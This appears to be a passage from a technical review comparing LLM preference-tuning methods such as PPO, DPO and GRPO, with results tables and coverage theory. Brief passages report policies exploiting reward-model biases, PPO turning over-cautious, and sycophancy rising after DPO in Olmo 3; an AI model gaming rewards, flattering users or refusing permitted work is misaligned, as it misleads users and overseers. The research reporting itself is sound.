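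Brown and colleagues credit the general form of this result to Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017). The result holds for one gradient step on new text. After that, the text comes from a slightly older policy, and the two kinds of update begin to differ. KLQ makes four passes over each batch, so it does not reduce to a plain policy gradient.

In A*-PO, the first-stage β thus sets the baseline. An infinite β gives the reference model's average accuracy, and a β near zero gives almost 1 if any of the eight responses was correct. Results improved as Brantley and colleagues lowered β from infinity towards 1/8, probably because the policy soon becomes more accurate than the reference model, so a somewhat optimistic baseline is closer to the policy's true average over the whole run.

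TBRM learns its baseline during training. Its additional gradient term moves V(x) towards the average regularised reward of the current policy, much as training a critic would, but with one value per prompt instead of one per token. At the start of the running example, V settles at 0.2 if the policy is held fixed. A correct answer then has a residual of −0.8 and a wrong one has a residual of 0.2, so TBRM pushes the policy in the same way as REINFORCE with an average-reward baseline.

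The most informative control for both methods would therefore be REINFORCE with the same baseline and the same number of responses. Neither paper includes it. The experiments support the conclusion that a low-compute baseline for each prompt can replace a critic or a group of responses, but without this control they don't show that the squared loss adds anything.

### Other sources of V

DQO and OREO, both from 2024, train a separate network to predict V alongside the policy. Yuan and colleagues classify both as minimising residuals at each position in the response, so in principle they can assign credit to single steps. OREO (offline reasoning optimisation) learns from responses gathered beforehand. ShiQ, from 2025, does not use a second network. It reads Q values from the logits, as TBRM does, but keeps a loss for each token and shifts the logits so that training starts from the reference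 model.

The Kimi k1.5 team estimated V from several responses by the current policy to each prompt. Yuan and colleagues question whether this estimate is accurate when the current policy is far from optimal. They also warn against learning V in rounds, with the previous round's V held fixed while the policy changes. In a two-action example they construct, this training never leaves its starting point, whereas TBRM's loss is lowest at the optimum. Because the example allows the network only two possible Q functions, it proves that the failure can happen but not that it is common.

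*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a June 2026 survey, groups TBRM with Q-SFT, which turns Q-learning into a modified form of supervised fine-tuning where token probabilities directly encode Q values. According to the survey, value-based methods could improve sample efficiency and allow off-policy learning, but they take extra design work because a pre-trained language model is a policy.

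### What the label leaves open

The labels "policy-based" and "value-based" are therefore poor guides to how a method behaves. KLQ and TBRM fit Q functions, but they produce an ordinary fine-tuned language model, as PPO does. The table lists the differences that affect resource requirements and use.

| Method | Where V comes from | Text used for training | What training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
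| PPO | A critic | New responses from the policy | The policy and the critic |
| KLQ | An extra output on the policy | New responses from the policy | The policy and its extra output |
| TBRM | The policy's logits | New responses in the experiments, any text in theory | The policy |
| A*-PO | Eight reference responses per prompt | New responses from the policy | The policy |
| DPO | Cancels between two responses | Fixed preference pairs | The policy |
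| Q♯ | A value network | Guided openings that the reference model completes | The value network only |

How much memory a method needs and how finely it can assign credit depend largely on where it stores V. PPO and KLQ have a value for every position, while TBRM and A*-PO in effect use one value for the whole response. On new responses, a squared loss and a policy gradient give the same update on average, so their average updates can differ only when the training text comes from another source.

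KLQ, TBRM and A*-PO build β into the language model's weights during training, as PPO and DPO do. Q♯ leaves the model frozen, so its guidance can be adjusted after training, but it needs extra computation for each token.

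## PPO against DPO on final quality

PPO and DPO both produce an ordinary language model that takes the same compute to run, so developers can compare the finished models directly. Explaining a difference in quality is harder, mainly because PPO trains on responses the model generates as it learns, while basic DPO uses fixed pairs of responses. If PPO beats basic DPO, the cause may be the training text, the loss or both.

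### Two studies from 2024

Xu and colleagues compared PPO with basic and iterative DPO on dialogue, safety and competitive programming. They concluded that PPO performed better in every case, but their figures show one exception, and the margins differ greatly between tasks.

The dialogue comparison used 7-billion-parameter models trained on Anthropic's conversation dataset, and scored their responses with a reward model not used in training. The supervised starting model scored 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. Iterative DPO closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between DPO and PPO. GPT-4 also compared responses to 100 prompts, reading each pair in both orders. It preferred PPO to DPO on 42 prompts and DPO to PPO on 30, with ties on the rest. PPO also beat iterative DPO by 36 to 28, but both margins are small enough that they could be due to chance.

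The safety test used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues treated the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B. Helpfulness is a reward-model score relative to Beaver, the model released with the dataset.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
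| Before preference training | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| As above, without pairs where both responses are unsafe | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| As above, also without pairs where both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO, after fine-tuning on safe responses | 99.6% | +4.47 |

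Iterative DPO produced a slightly higher share of safe responses than PPO (100 per cent against 98.6 per cent with the original Llama), but PPO's responses were much more helpful. A model can always be safe by refusing to answer, and PPO became over-cautious when Xu and colleagues removed every pair whose two responses had the same safety label. Basic DPO was far more sensitive than PPO to the choice of data and starting model, with a safety rate that ranged from 55 to 96 per cent, while PPO's stayed above 92 per cent in every setting.

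The widest gap was on CodeContests, a collection of competition programming problems. Code Llama 34B wrote 1,000 programs for each problem, and up to ten that passed the public tests were then run on the hidden tests. The starting model solved 15.2 per cent of the test problems. PPO raised this to 22.4 per cent, while iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2 per cent and basic DPO to zero. After one pass through the data, the DPO model was writing meaningless fragments of code.

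A score of zero means that training broke the model. A developer would then keep the starting model, so PPO's gain of 7.2 points over that model measures its benefit better than its lead over DPO does. On the introductory problems in APPS, PPO gained 5.8 points with the 34-billion-parameter model and 2.7 with the 13-billion one, but lost 0.6 with the 7-billion one. Iterative DPO finished below the starting model at all three sizes. Some of its training pairs used a correct solution from the dataset, which Xu and colleagues substituted whenever the model's five attempts all failed.

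PPO also received more tuning. Xu and colleagues made the three changes to the basic algorithm described earlier, trained for 16 passes over the programming problems, and chose the best checkpoint on validation data. For DPO they tried several batch sizes and stopped after one pass because longer training made the model worse. Without the three changes, PPO fell behind iterative DPO on APPS, solving 18.0 per cent of the introductory problems with the largest model, compared with 34.2 per cent for iterative DPO.

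On dialogue, PPO beat DPO even without those changes, but its lead depended on β. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 cut PPO's score from 0.718 to 0.629, while DPO's fell only from 0.611 to 0.597.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) changed one ingredient of training at a time. Better preference data made the largest difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points. The choice of algorithm came second, with PPO beating DPO by up to 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in general domains. Better reward models came third and extra training prompts last. PPO's lead was fairly consistent across datasets, but much smaller than its lead on CodeContests.

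### The same prompts and rewards for both

Later comparisons mostly use GRPO in place of PPO with a critic, and some also train DPO on responses generated during training. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with GRPO and DPO on the same prompts and rewards. They varied how often the copy of the model that writes the responses received the latest weights. The copy was updated at every step in GRPO and online DPO, every 5, 10 or 100 steps in semi-online DPO, and never in offline DPO, where the starting model wrote all the responses.

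One set of runs used mathematics problems with a program that checks answers. Another used real user requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and a reward model. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are chat benchmarks on which a language model judges the responses, here either a GPT-4 version from November 2023 or GPT-4o. The table gives accuracy or benchmark score in per cent. (The paper swaps two column headings for the chat results; the table below follows the labelling that agrees with its other results.)

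| Test | Before training | Offline DPO | Semi-online DPO, 10 steps | Online DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 47.4 | 53.7 | 57.2 | 58.7 | 58.1 |
| NuminaMath | 33.9 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 39.6 | 38.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 23.7 | 28.8 | 31.4 | 32.9 | 33.6 |
| AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | 27.3 | 53.2 | 81.6 | 83.1 | 75.2 |
| AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | 32.0 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 59.1 |
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | 21.3 | 38.3 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 55.0 |
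| Arena-Hard, GPT-4o | 27.8 | 38.2 | 43.0 | 50.4 | 54.3 |

On MATH500, switching from offline to online responses while keeping the same loss added 5.0 points, whereas switching from online DPO to GRPO changed the score by only 0.6 points. The other two mathematics tests show the same pattern. On chat, online responses added 12 to 30 points. Online DPO beat GRPO on three of the four chat measures, and GRPO did better on the fourth, Arena-Hard judged by GPT-4o.

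The experiment also separates the effect of online data from that of a reward model, because the reward model chose the best and worst responses for offline DPO too. An explicit reward model therefore does not close the gap on its own. However, the experiment used only one starting model. The standard errors, about one point on MATH500, reflect repeated sampling from a trained model, not variation between training runs.

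The near-tie in mathematics is less surprising when the two gradients are written side by side. Suppose a model writes four responses to a problem, two correct and two wrong. Lanchantin and colleagues' version of GRPO subtracts the average reward of 0.5, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. Ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, the update is

½(g₁ + g₂ − g₃ − g₄),

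where g is the gradient of a response's log probability and the first two responses are correct. This equals the average of g_correct − g_wrong over the four possible pairs. DPO's update for a pair is the same difference multiplied by βσ(−m), where m is the margin. On the same new responses, both losses therefore push in similar directions and differ mainly in how much weight each pair gets. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried DPO on all correct-wrong pairs at once, and a sum of the two losses. Neither made a substantial difference.

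### How far small-model rankings carry over

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested more algorithms and model sizes, with about 240 runs of Qwen 2.5 Instruct models on shared code. The training problems came from GSM8K, and the preference pairs came from the models' own attempts. The table gives accuracy in per cent. SFT is supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and divides each log probability by the response's length.

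| Method | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | MATH, 1.5B | GSM8K, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | – | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 27.0 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 26.5 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 26.7 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | 26.6 | – |

GRPO led DPO by 8.9 points on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters but was slightly behind at 0.5 billion. Li suggests that GRPO needs a model that already finds enough correct solutions to learn from. The two methods were level on the harder MATH problems, so GRPO's lead did not carry over to problems unlike those it had trained on.

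SimPO went from last place to first as the models grew, but much of that reversal comes from the grading, because the main score counts only answers in the required format. At 7 billion parameters, a more flexible grader would give SimPO about 80.9 per cent and SFT about 80.3, reducing the gap between them from 9.4 points to 0.6. Li did not run GRPO above 1.5 billion parameters and reports no PPO results, so the study does not show how online reinforcement learning compares with DPO on larger models.

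Every method in Li's main comparison used the same learning rate. This prevents researchers from tuning their favourite method, but it can handicap one that needs different settings. GSPO and CISPO, two relatives of GRPO, scored 39.6 and 5.2 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters. CISPO's KL estimates were not valid numbers, which suggests a faulty set-up more than a poor algorithm. DPO also had a penalty for moving away from the reference model (β = 0.1), while GRPO had none, which favours GRPO when accuracy is the only measure.

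Li also compared DPO with 19 variants, using five random seeds each, and none was reliably better. The best, ORPO, averaged 53.9 per cent to DPO's 49.8, but the difference missed the strict threshold needed for 19 comparisons. DPO's results had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so five runs per variant could easily miss a real gain of three or four. The experiment therefore cannot establish Li's conclusion that the choice of loss is worth only about one point.

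Wu and colleagues (2025), whom Li cites, argue that GRPO and DPO are theoretically equivalent. Li sees the 8.9-point gap as partial evidence against this. But the gradients match only when both methods learn from the same responses, and Li's DPO runs used pairs collected in advance. The gap is therefore compatible with the finding of Lanchantin and colleagues that online data gave a similar advantage, while the choice of loss made almost no difference.

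A smaller test in *Programming by Backprop* (2025) had a similar result. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained to evaluate simple arithmetic programs, DPO did considerably better than supervised fine-tuning, and GRPO did better than DPO. The paper suggests this may be because GRPO uses on-policy data.

### Recipes that use both

Developers can combine methods. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, two families of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that these stages used about 2.3 million examples, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts, respectively. The last stage used a form of GRPO without a KL penalty.

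In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 tested whether DPO was worth keeping as a stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model, starting once from the supervised model and once from the DPO model. Starting from the DPO model gave the best overall result, and the run from the supervised model did not overtake it on any test. The two runs finished at about the same level on tests that the reinforcement learning targeted directly, so DPO helped mostly in areas that the later rewards did not cover.

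In these development runs, Olmo averaged 72.9 per cent over ten benchmarks after DPO and 74.1 after DPO followed by reinforcement learning. The 1.2-point gain is not a direct comparison of the two algorithms, because the second stage started from the first stage's result and learned from different information. Many of the DPO pairs contrasted a response from Qwen3-32B with one from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, so Olmo could learn abilities from a stronger model during that stage. In the reinforcement-learning stage, it had to build on what it could already do some of the time.

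Average scores can also hide a loss of quality elsewhere. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B gave in to a user's view. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. It was lower after DPO on pairs judged by a GPT model than after DPO on the pairs from the large and small Qwen models. The data therefore explains at least part of the increase, and another DPO dataset might not cause it.

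### Length, judges and leaked tests

Reward models often favour long answers, and online training gives a policy repeated chances to exploit this bias. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs, responses grew longer during online and semi-online training. The researchers chose checkpoints using a length-adjusted reward, and the AlpacaEval scores above also correct for length. These corrections reduce the bias but may not remove it. Xu and colleagues capped dialogue responses at 256 tokens, which limited how much PPO could gain from longer answers.

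Some recipes penalise length during training instead. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an open model whose training ended with online reinforcement learning against a reward model, with a penalty for overlong responses. The penalty applied only when the original score was positive, which is an arbitrary cut-off because reward-model scores have no natural zero. The result of comparing such training with DPO would depend partly on how the penalty was designed.

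The choice of judge can affect scores as much as the choice of algorithm. The same online DPO model scored 83.1 per cent on AlpacaEval with the older GPT-4 as judge and 62.8 with GPT-4o, a larger difference than any between online DPO and GRPO in that study. The report on *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model family, describes tests of offline, length-normalised and online DPO. It warns against comparing scores across its tables because the preliminary tests used open Llama and Qwen models as judges, while the main evaluation used GPT models.

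A narrow set of tests can also favour one method by accident. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on WildChat requests, online DPO raised the GPT-4o AlpacaEval score from 32.0 to 62.8 but cut accuracy on MATH500 from 47.4 to 35.0. With chat tests alone, this model would have looked like a clear success. Training on chat and mathematics together raised both scores, to 65.6 on AlpacaEval and 57.3 on MATH500.

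The MATH and AMC 2023 problems were public before Llama 3.1 was released, so the model may have seen some of them in pre-training. Such leaks distort absolute scores more than rankings, because every method in the comparison started from the same weights. They could still favor online training, which reinforces any correct answers the model produces, including partly memorized ones, while DPO on another model's responses may never reinforce them. Testing on problems written after Llama 3.1's release would remove this doubt.

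### What favours DPO

Basic DPO needs much less compute because it generates no new responses during training. In Li's experiments, GRPO took about six times as long as supervised fine-tuning at 1.5 billion parameters. At 0.5 billion, it used 46 times as much compute as the best offline methods and scored slightly lower. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, offline DPO achieved 44 to 56 per cent of online DPO's gains in mathematics and 24 to 46 per cent of its gains in chat. That may be enough for a developer who already has suitable preference pairs.

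Semi-online DPO scored 58.9 per cent on MATH500 when the model that generates responses was updated only every 100 steps, which is as good as fully online training. The long intervals between updates let the software generate many responses in parallel without waiting for new weights.

However, DPO is less simple when run online. Lanchantin and colleagues saw training runs diverge suddenly, and found the 100-step interval too unstable for chat. They reduced the collapses by raising epsilon, a small constant in the optimiser that limits the size of updates when gradients are close to zero. In mathematics, responses could also become extremely short unless the reference model was updated along with the policy. Adding a likelihood term to the loss, the usual remedy for displacement, did not help because the preferred responses were not losing much probability in these runs.

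Online data can even be a disadvantage if the reward model is poor. *CroCo* (2026) compared offline and online DPO on Danish tasks with EuroLLM-9B. Offline DPO improved the average by about 0.6 points and held that gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and fluctuated more. The paper attributes this to the online policy learning to exploit biases in an external reward model. Offline DPO uses the reward model only once, to label a fixed dataset, so the policy cannot keep finding new errors to exploit. However, the difference is small, and the Danish tests include language-inference tasks that a general reward model does not measure directly.

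### Where the ranking is firm

The evidence is strongest that online training beats DPO on fixed pairs in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and the model already solves some of the problems. In mathematics, this ranking holds for Llama 3.1 8B, and for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems like those it trained on. The programming evidence is older and comes mainly from Xu and colleagues, whose PPO needed careful tuning to beat DPO. Neither online DPO nor GRPO is clearly better in mathematics, and the newer studies do not compare online DPO with a well-tuned PPO that has a critic.

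For open-ended chat, online training had a large lead with one strong reward model and no lead in the Danish experiment, so its advantage may depend on the quality of the reward model. Whether GRPO or online DPO ranks higher depends on the judge. On safety, PPO combined safe answers with helpful ones better than iterative DPO did, but this result comes from only one dataset and two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023.

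## How much data each method needs

Fine-tuning uses preference labels, rollouts and reward queries, which are counted separately. A reward query is one score from a reward model or one check by a program.

The table shows what each method spends. HyPO, a hybrid of DPO and online training, appears because it needs rollouts but no reward queries.

| Method | Preference labels | Rollouts | Reward queries |
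|---|---|---|---|
| Basic DPO | All its training data | None | None |
| HyPO | The same as basic DPO | Throughout training | None |
| PPO, GRPO or online DPO with a reward model | To train the reward model | Throughout training | One per rollout |
| GRPO with a checking program | None | Throughout training | One per rollout |
| Q♯ with a checking program | None | To train the value network | One per rollout |

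In the TBRM experiments, PPO training used about 97,000 sampled responses and GRPO about 389,000. Zhou and colleagues collected roughly 215,000 responses to train Q♯ on GSM8K, sampling 16 for each of some 6,700 problems in each of two rounds. These figures come from different models and problems, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

A reward model trained on a fixed set of labels can score any number of rollouts, but its scores add no new information about what people prefer. Researchers have offered several explanations for why online training still does better than DPO on the same labels.

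### What the data must cover

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difference to coverage. It assumes that the reference model wrote the responses in the preference data and compares two conditions.

Global coverage requires a number C such that

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

for every prompt x, every response y and every policy π that training might produce. Local coverage requires the same inequality only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is below some limit. Its constant, C_local, is never larger than C.

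Let e be the mean squared error of the learned reward (for DPO, the implicit reward) on the reference model's text. Under global coverage, DPO's shortfall on the KL-regularised objective is at most proportional to C√e; otherwise, DPO has no guarantee. A method that trains a separate reward model and applies the KL penalty to its own samples needs only local coverage, and its shortfall is at most proportional to C_local√e.

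DPO can fail even when its loss is at its minimum. Suppose three responses have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the first two both have a true reward of zero, and β is 0.1. People choose between the first two equally often, and the best policy is the reference model itself. A policy with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 gives each of the first two responses an implicit reward of 0.1 × ln(0.45/0.5) ≈ −0.01, which is close to the true value. It also predicts an even split between them, so it minimizes the DPO loss. But it sometimes produces the third response, which the reference model never does, so its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

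Global coverage fails here because the ratio for the third response is 0.10/0. Local coverage holds, because any policy with a finite KL divergence gives that response zero probability, and the other two ratios cannot exceed 2. This counterexample works with bounded rewards and evenly divided opinions, whereas the one by Xu and colleagues relied on unanimous labels, which imply an infinite reward.

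A language model assigns every response a nonzero probability, so global coverage technically holds, but the constant C is too large to be useful. There are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses, so the least likely one has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷. If a policy could learn to always give that response, C would be at least 10⁴⁷.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local constant can also be large. A policy only 1 nat from the reference model can give a probability of 0.1 to a response that the reference model produces less than twice in a million attempts, a ratio of about 57,000. Their theorem also assumes that the reward model's scores stay within fixed limits. If the scores lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, the guarantee needs local coverage for policies up to 20 nats from the reference model. The theory therefore shows which method has the weaker requirement, but not how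 many labels either one needs.

Coverage also depends on how the network generalises. Song and colleagues describe three responses whose features lie on a line, with the second halfway between the first and the third. Suppose all three start with a probability of one third, and the data compares only the first two, with the second labelled as better. If training makes the second response e times as likely as the first, the network must make the third e² times as likely as the first. The probabilities become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the preferred response has lost probability to one that never appeared in the data. This helps if the true reward also rises along the line, because the third response is then the best, but it would do harm if the reward did not.

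HyPO tests part of the coverage account. It trains with the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from the current policy's own responses. When a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained to summarise Reddit posts, HyPO raised its win rate from 44.4 per cent with DPO to 50.5 and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. The win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model rose by 4.3 points. HyPO still had a lower win rate than published results for PPO, so poor control of the KL divergence seems to explain only some of DPO's disadvantage.

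### Early tests of the online advantage

Before these theories appeared, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested several simpler explanations. The experiments used T5X models, mostly with 770 million parameters. These models are now outdated, but the experimental design is still instructive.

A preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled the pairs in four public datasets, in place of human judges. Offline training applied the IPO loss to these pairs. Online training used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which labelled new responses from the policy, and then applied the IPO loss to those responses. At equal KL divergence, online training generally won more comparisons on all four datasets, even though the experiment included many settings for offline training and only one for online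 training.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data covers more responses | Save all the data from an online run, shuffle it and train offline on it | Little improvement, except on one chat dataset |
| The fixed responses are too poor | Train offline on responses from the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Policies are worse than preference models at telling good responses from bad | Compare accuracy at this with the quality of the text | Policies were less accurate, but accuracy did not predict quality |
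| Losses that contrast two responses cause the problem | Imitate the better response of each pair instead | The gap remained on two of three datasets |
| The models are too small | Train policies of up to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed but did not close |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Without shuffling, offline training on the saved data repeats the online run exactly, so shuffling changes only the order of the examples. A little shuffling did no harm, but a lot of it lowered performance sharply. This fits the later finding by Lanchantin and colleagues that semi-online DPO can match fully online DPO.

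Tang and colleagues treat the result as evidence that data coverage is not a full explanation. This does not contradict the theorem of Song and colleagues, because the saved data covers only the responses that one online run visited, while global coverage concerns every response that the offline policy might drift towards. Coverage explained more in some of the other tests. Shuffled online data matched online training when the loss only imitated the better response. On two of three datasets, it also came closer to online training as the policies got larger.

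Offline training improved most when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. Pairs of better responses from later policies helped less. A developer with a limited number of labels should therefore use them on text that the model already tends to write.

### Why a separate reward model can save labels

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) begins by proving that, in theory, training a reward model first has no advantage over training the policy directly. Both methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum of each loss.

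Their experiments contradicted this. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both routes. The reward model and the policy started from the same network and were trained on the same labels. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a pair. Online DPO did clearly better, and it even improved a model that had already gone through DPO on the same labels.

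Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a response is simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right direction at every junction. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a separate reward model needs fewer labels, and reinforcement learning can then train the policy on rollouts rather than labels.

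Several results fit this account. The separate reward model predicted preferences on new pairs better than DPO's implicit reward did, and a much smaller reward model was almost as good at choosing the best of several summaries. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely changed its win rate, which suggests that more rollouts alone were not the cause.

If this account is right, the online advantage should also disappear when judging an output is as hard as writing it. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first, they used two-word summaries, and online DPO added about one percentage point. In the second, they rewarded full summaries for matching the words of a reference summary, which a judge can assess only by knowing the reference, and online DPO gave no improvement.

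Neither test isolates the cause. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so the preference data covers them better, and the coverage theory predicts the same result. In the word-matching test, a reward model without access to the reference summaries may be inaccurate, and online training gains little from inaccurate scores under any theory.

The advantage also stayed at 10 to 12 points as the researchers reduced the number of labels. If their explanation is right, the advantage would vanish with unlimited labels, but the dataset was apparently too small to show this.

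Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, reach a similar conclusion more formally. With unlimited data, which method does better depends on what each network can represent. If the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the optimum, DPO and the two-stage method are equally good. If only the policy is too limited, the two-stage method does at least as well, because it finds the best policy available, while DPO may not. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well. If both are too limited, either can do better.

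In DPO, the policy is harder to learn than a reward model because it must represent the soft-optimal Q function, which can be complicated even when the reward is simple. In the running example, a reward model only has to recognise a correct answer. The optimal policy must also favour method A over method B by an amount that depends on how often the reference model succeeds after each choice.

Shi and colleagues compare how much preference data a reward model and DPO need for a task with two-token responses. The reward depends on only k of the first token's d features, plus a known effect of the second token. With n preference pairs, a reward model that exploits this sparsity has an error of about (k log d)/n, while DPO's is at least about d/n. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, these errors are about 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constant factors.

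The proof supports ordinary reward models less than these figures suggest. The lower rate requires searching every possible set of k features, which is impractical when d is large. For an efficient method, the paper proves only an error bound of about √(k log d/n). DPO's lower bound applies once n is about d² or more. At n = 1,000,000, the bounds are 0.00007 for the full search, 0.001 for DPO and 0.008 for the efficient method. The efficient method may do better than its bound, but the theorem doesn't show that it beats DPO in this range.

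Shi and colleagues ran small experiments that offer more direct evidence. They trained GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs about safety and general quality. With fewer pairs, a separate reward model ranked responses better than DPO's implicit reward did. When they trained only the last part of the reward model, online DPO produced the better policy, as the theory predicts for a weak reward model.

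Both papers support the idea that a reward model can make better use of scarce labels than DPO can, provided the reward is easy to learn. Swamy and colleagues offer the better evidence on generated text, while Shi and colleagues show more clearly when the advantage should reverse. Neither result applies when a program checks the answers, because training then needs no preference labels and the main difficulty is finding correct responses.

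### The price of rare successes

For rewards of 0 or 1, Zhou and colleagues prove a bound on how quickly Q♯ approaches the optimal policy. Let p be the reference model's chance of success from a given partial text and next token. Over K rounds, the total shortfall on the KL-regularised objective is at most a constant times

A · (√(L · Σ E[(1 − p)/p]) + L · max(1/p)).

Here A is the number of possible next tokens, and L measures how hard it is to learn the success probabilities. The sum runs over all rounds and all positions in the response. The average E is over partial texts the guided model reaches, each followed by a random token. The maximum is over positions the reference model can reach. The proof assumes the value network can represent the true success probabilities.

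The quantity (1 − p)/p also appears in ordinary sampling, because if a developer estimates p from n rollouts, the standard error as a fraction of p is √((1 − p)/(np)). The table compares a problem that the reference model solves one time in five with one it solves one time in a thousand.

| | p = 0.2 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| (1 − p)/p | 4 | 999 |
| Average number of rollouts to the first success | 5 | 1,000 |
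| Rollouts needed to estimate p with a standard error of half its value | 16 | About 4,000 |
| Groups of 16 rollouts with no success | 2.8% | 98.4% |

If p were the same at every position, lowering p from 0.2 to 0.001 would multiply the number of rounds needed for the same guarantee by 200 to 250. The bound is useful for comparisons like this one, but not for predicting the actual number of rounds, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the factor A makes it far too high.

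The bound does not depend on β, so a weaker KL penalty does not make success probabilities harder to learn. For other kinds of reward, the general theorem has a term that grows exponentially with 1/β. If the optimal value after some token is 1 below the highest possible reward, that term is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, at β = 0.1.

GRPO has the same problem, because the model learns nothing from a group with no success. At p = 0.001, a group would need 693 rollouts to have a 50% chance of containing a success. Online DPO with a checking program is also affected, because it needs a correct response to form a pair. The one-rollout method A*-PO also relies on the reference model having some minimum chance of success.

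Once GRPO finds a success, its update makes similar responses more likely, so the next success tends to come sooner. Q♯ doesn't get this benefit because it always estimates the success rate of the frozen reference model. Suppose a solution needs three unlikely steps, each with a probability of 0.1. The reference model succeeds one time in ten after the first two steps, but only one time in a thousand from the start. Q♯ can quickly learn to guide the last step if it reaches that point, but it needs many more rollouts to learn to guide the first. MAVIS avoids this problem by learning the values of the guided policy instead.

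### Exploring beyond familiar responses

An exploration bonus makes a policy more likely to try responses that it would otherwise rarely sample. Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), a 2024 method, adds such a bonus to online DPO. An extra term in the loss lowers the probability of responses drawn from the reference model, which shifts the policy towards responses that model is less likely to produce. New preference labels then show which of these are good.

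Zhou and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the theory behind XPO and similar methods. It assumes that training can solve a difficult optimisation problem, and it relies on strong conditions on the task's structure. Those conditions matter because there are too many possible responses to try one by one, so an exploration bonus can save rollouts only if one failure teaches the network to avoid many similar responses.

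The 2026 conference version of the paper by Shi and colleagues examines PILAF, another way to choose what to sample. PILAF draws some pairs of responses from the current policy. For the other pairs, it draws one response from a version of the policy moved further from the reference model and one from a version moved back towards it. In the running example, the optimal policy answers correctly with probability 0.65. At β = 0.5, the version further from the reference model answers correctly with probability 0.83, and the version closer to it with probability 0.40. A pair from these two versions contains one correct and one wrong answer 56 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for two responses from the optimal policy.

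With this sampling, each online DPO update points in nearly the same direction as an update on the true KL-regularised objective, provided that rewards are not too large and the policy already fits them fairly well. Shi and colleagues also prove that online DPO with this sampling cannot always close the gap with the two-stage method when the policy is too limited to represent the optimum. PILAF also does not help to find a first success, because the policy equals the reference model at the start of training, and so do its bolder and more cautious versions.

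DPO pairs can include correct solutions from another source that the model itself would almost never write, and that sampling would take too long to find. Developers can take preferred responses from a stronger model, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3, or from a dataset of correct solutions, as Xu and colleagues did for programming. But DPO's guarantees are weakest for such pairs, because the model covers them poorly.

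## How far each method moves from the base model

The KL divergence from the reference model limits how much a policy can gain from a reward model's mistakes. It is also linked to the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning, although studies disagree about how closely.

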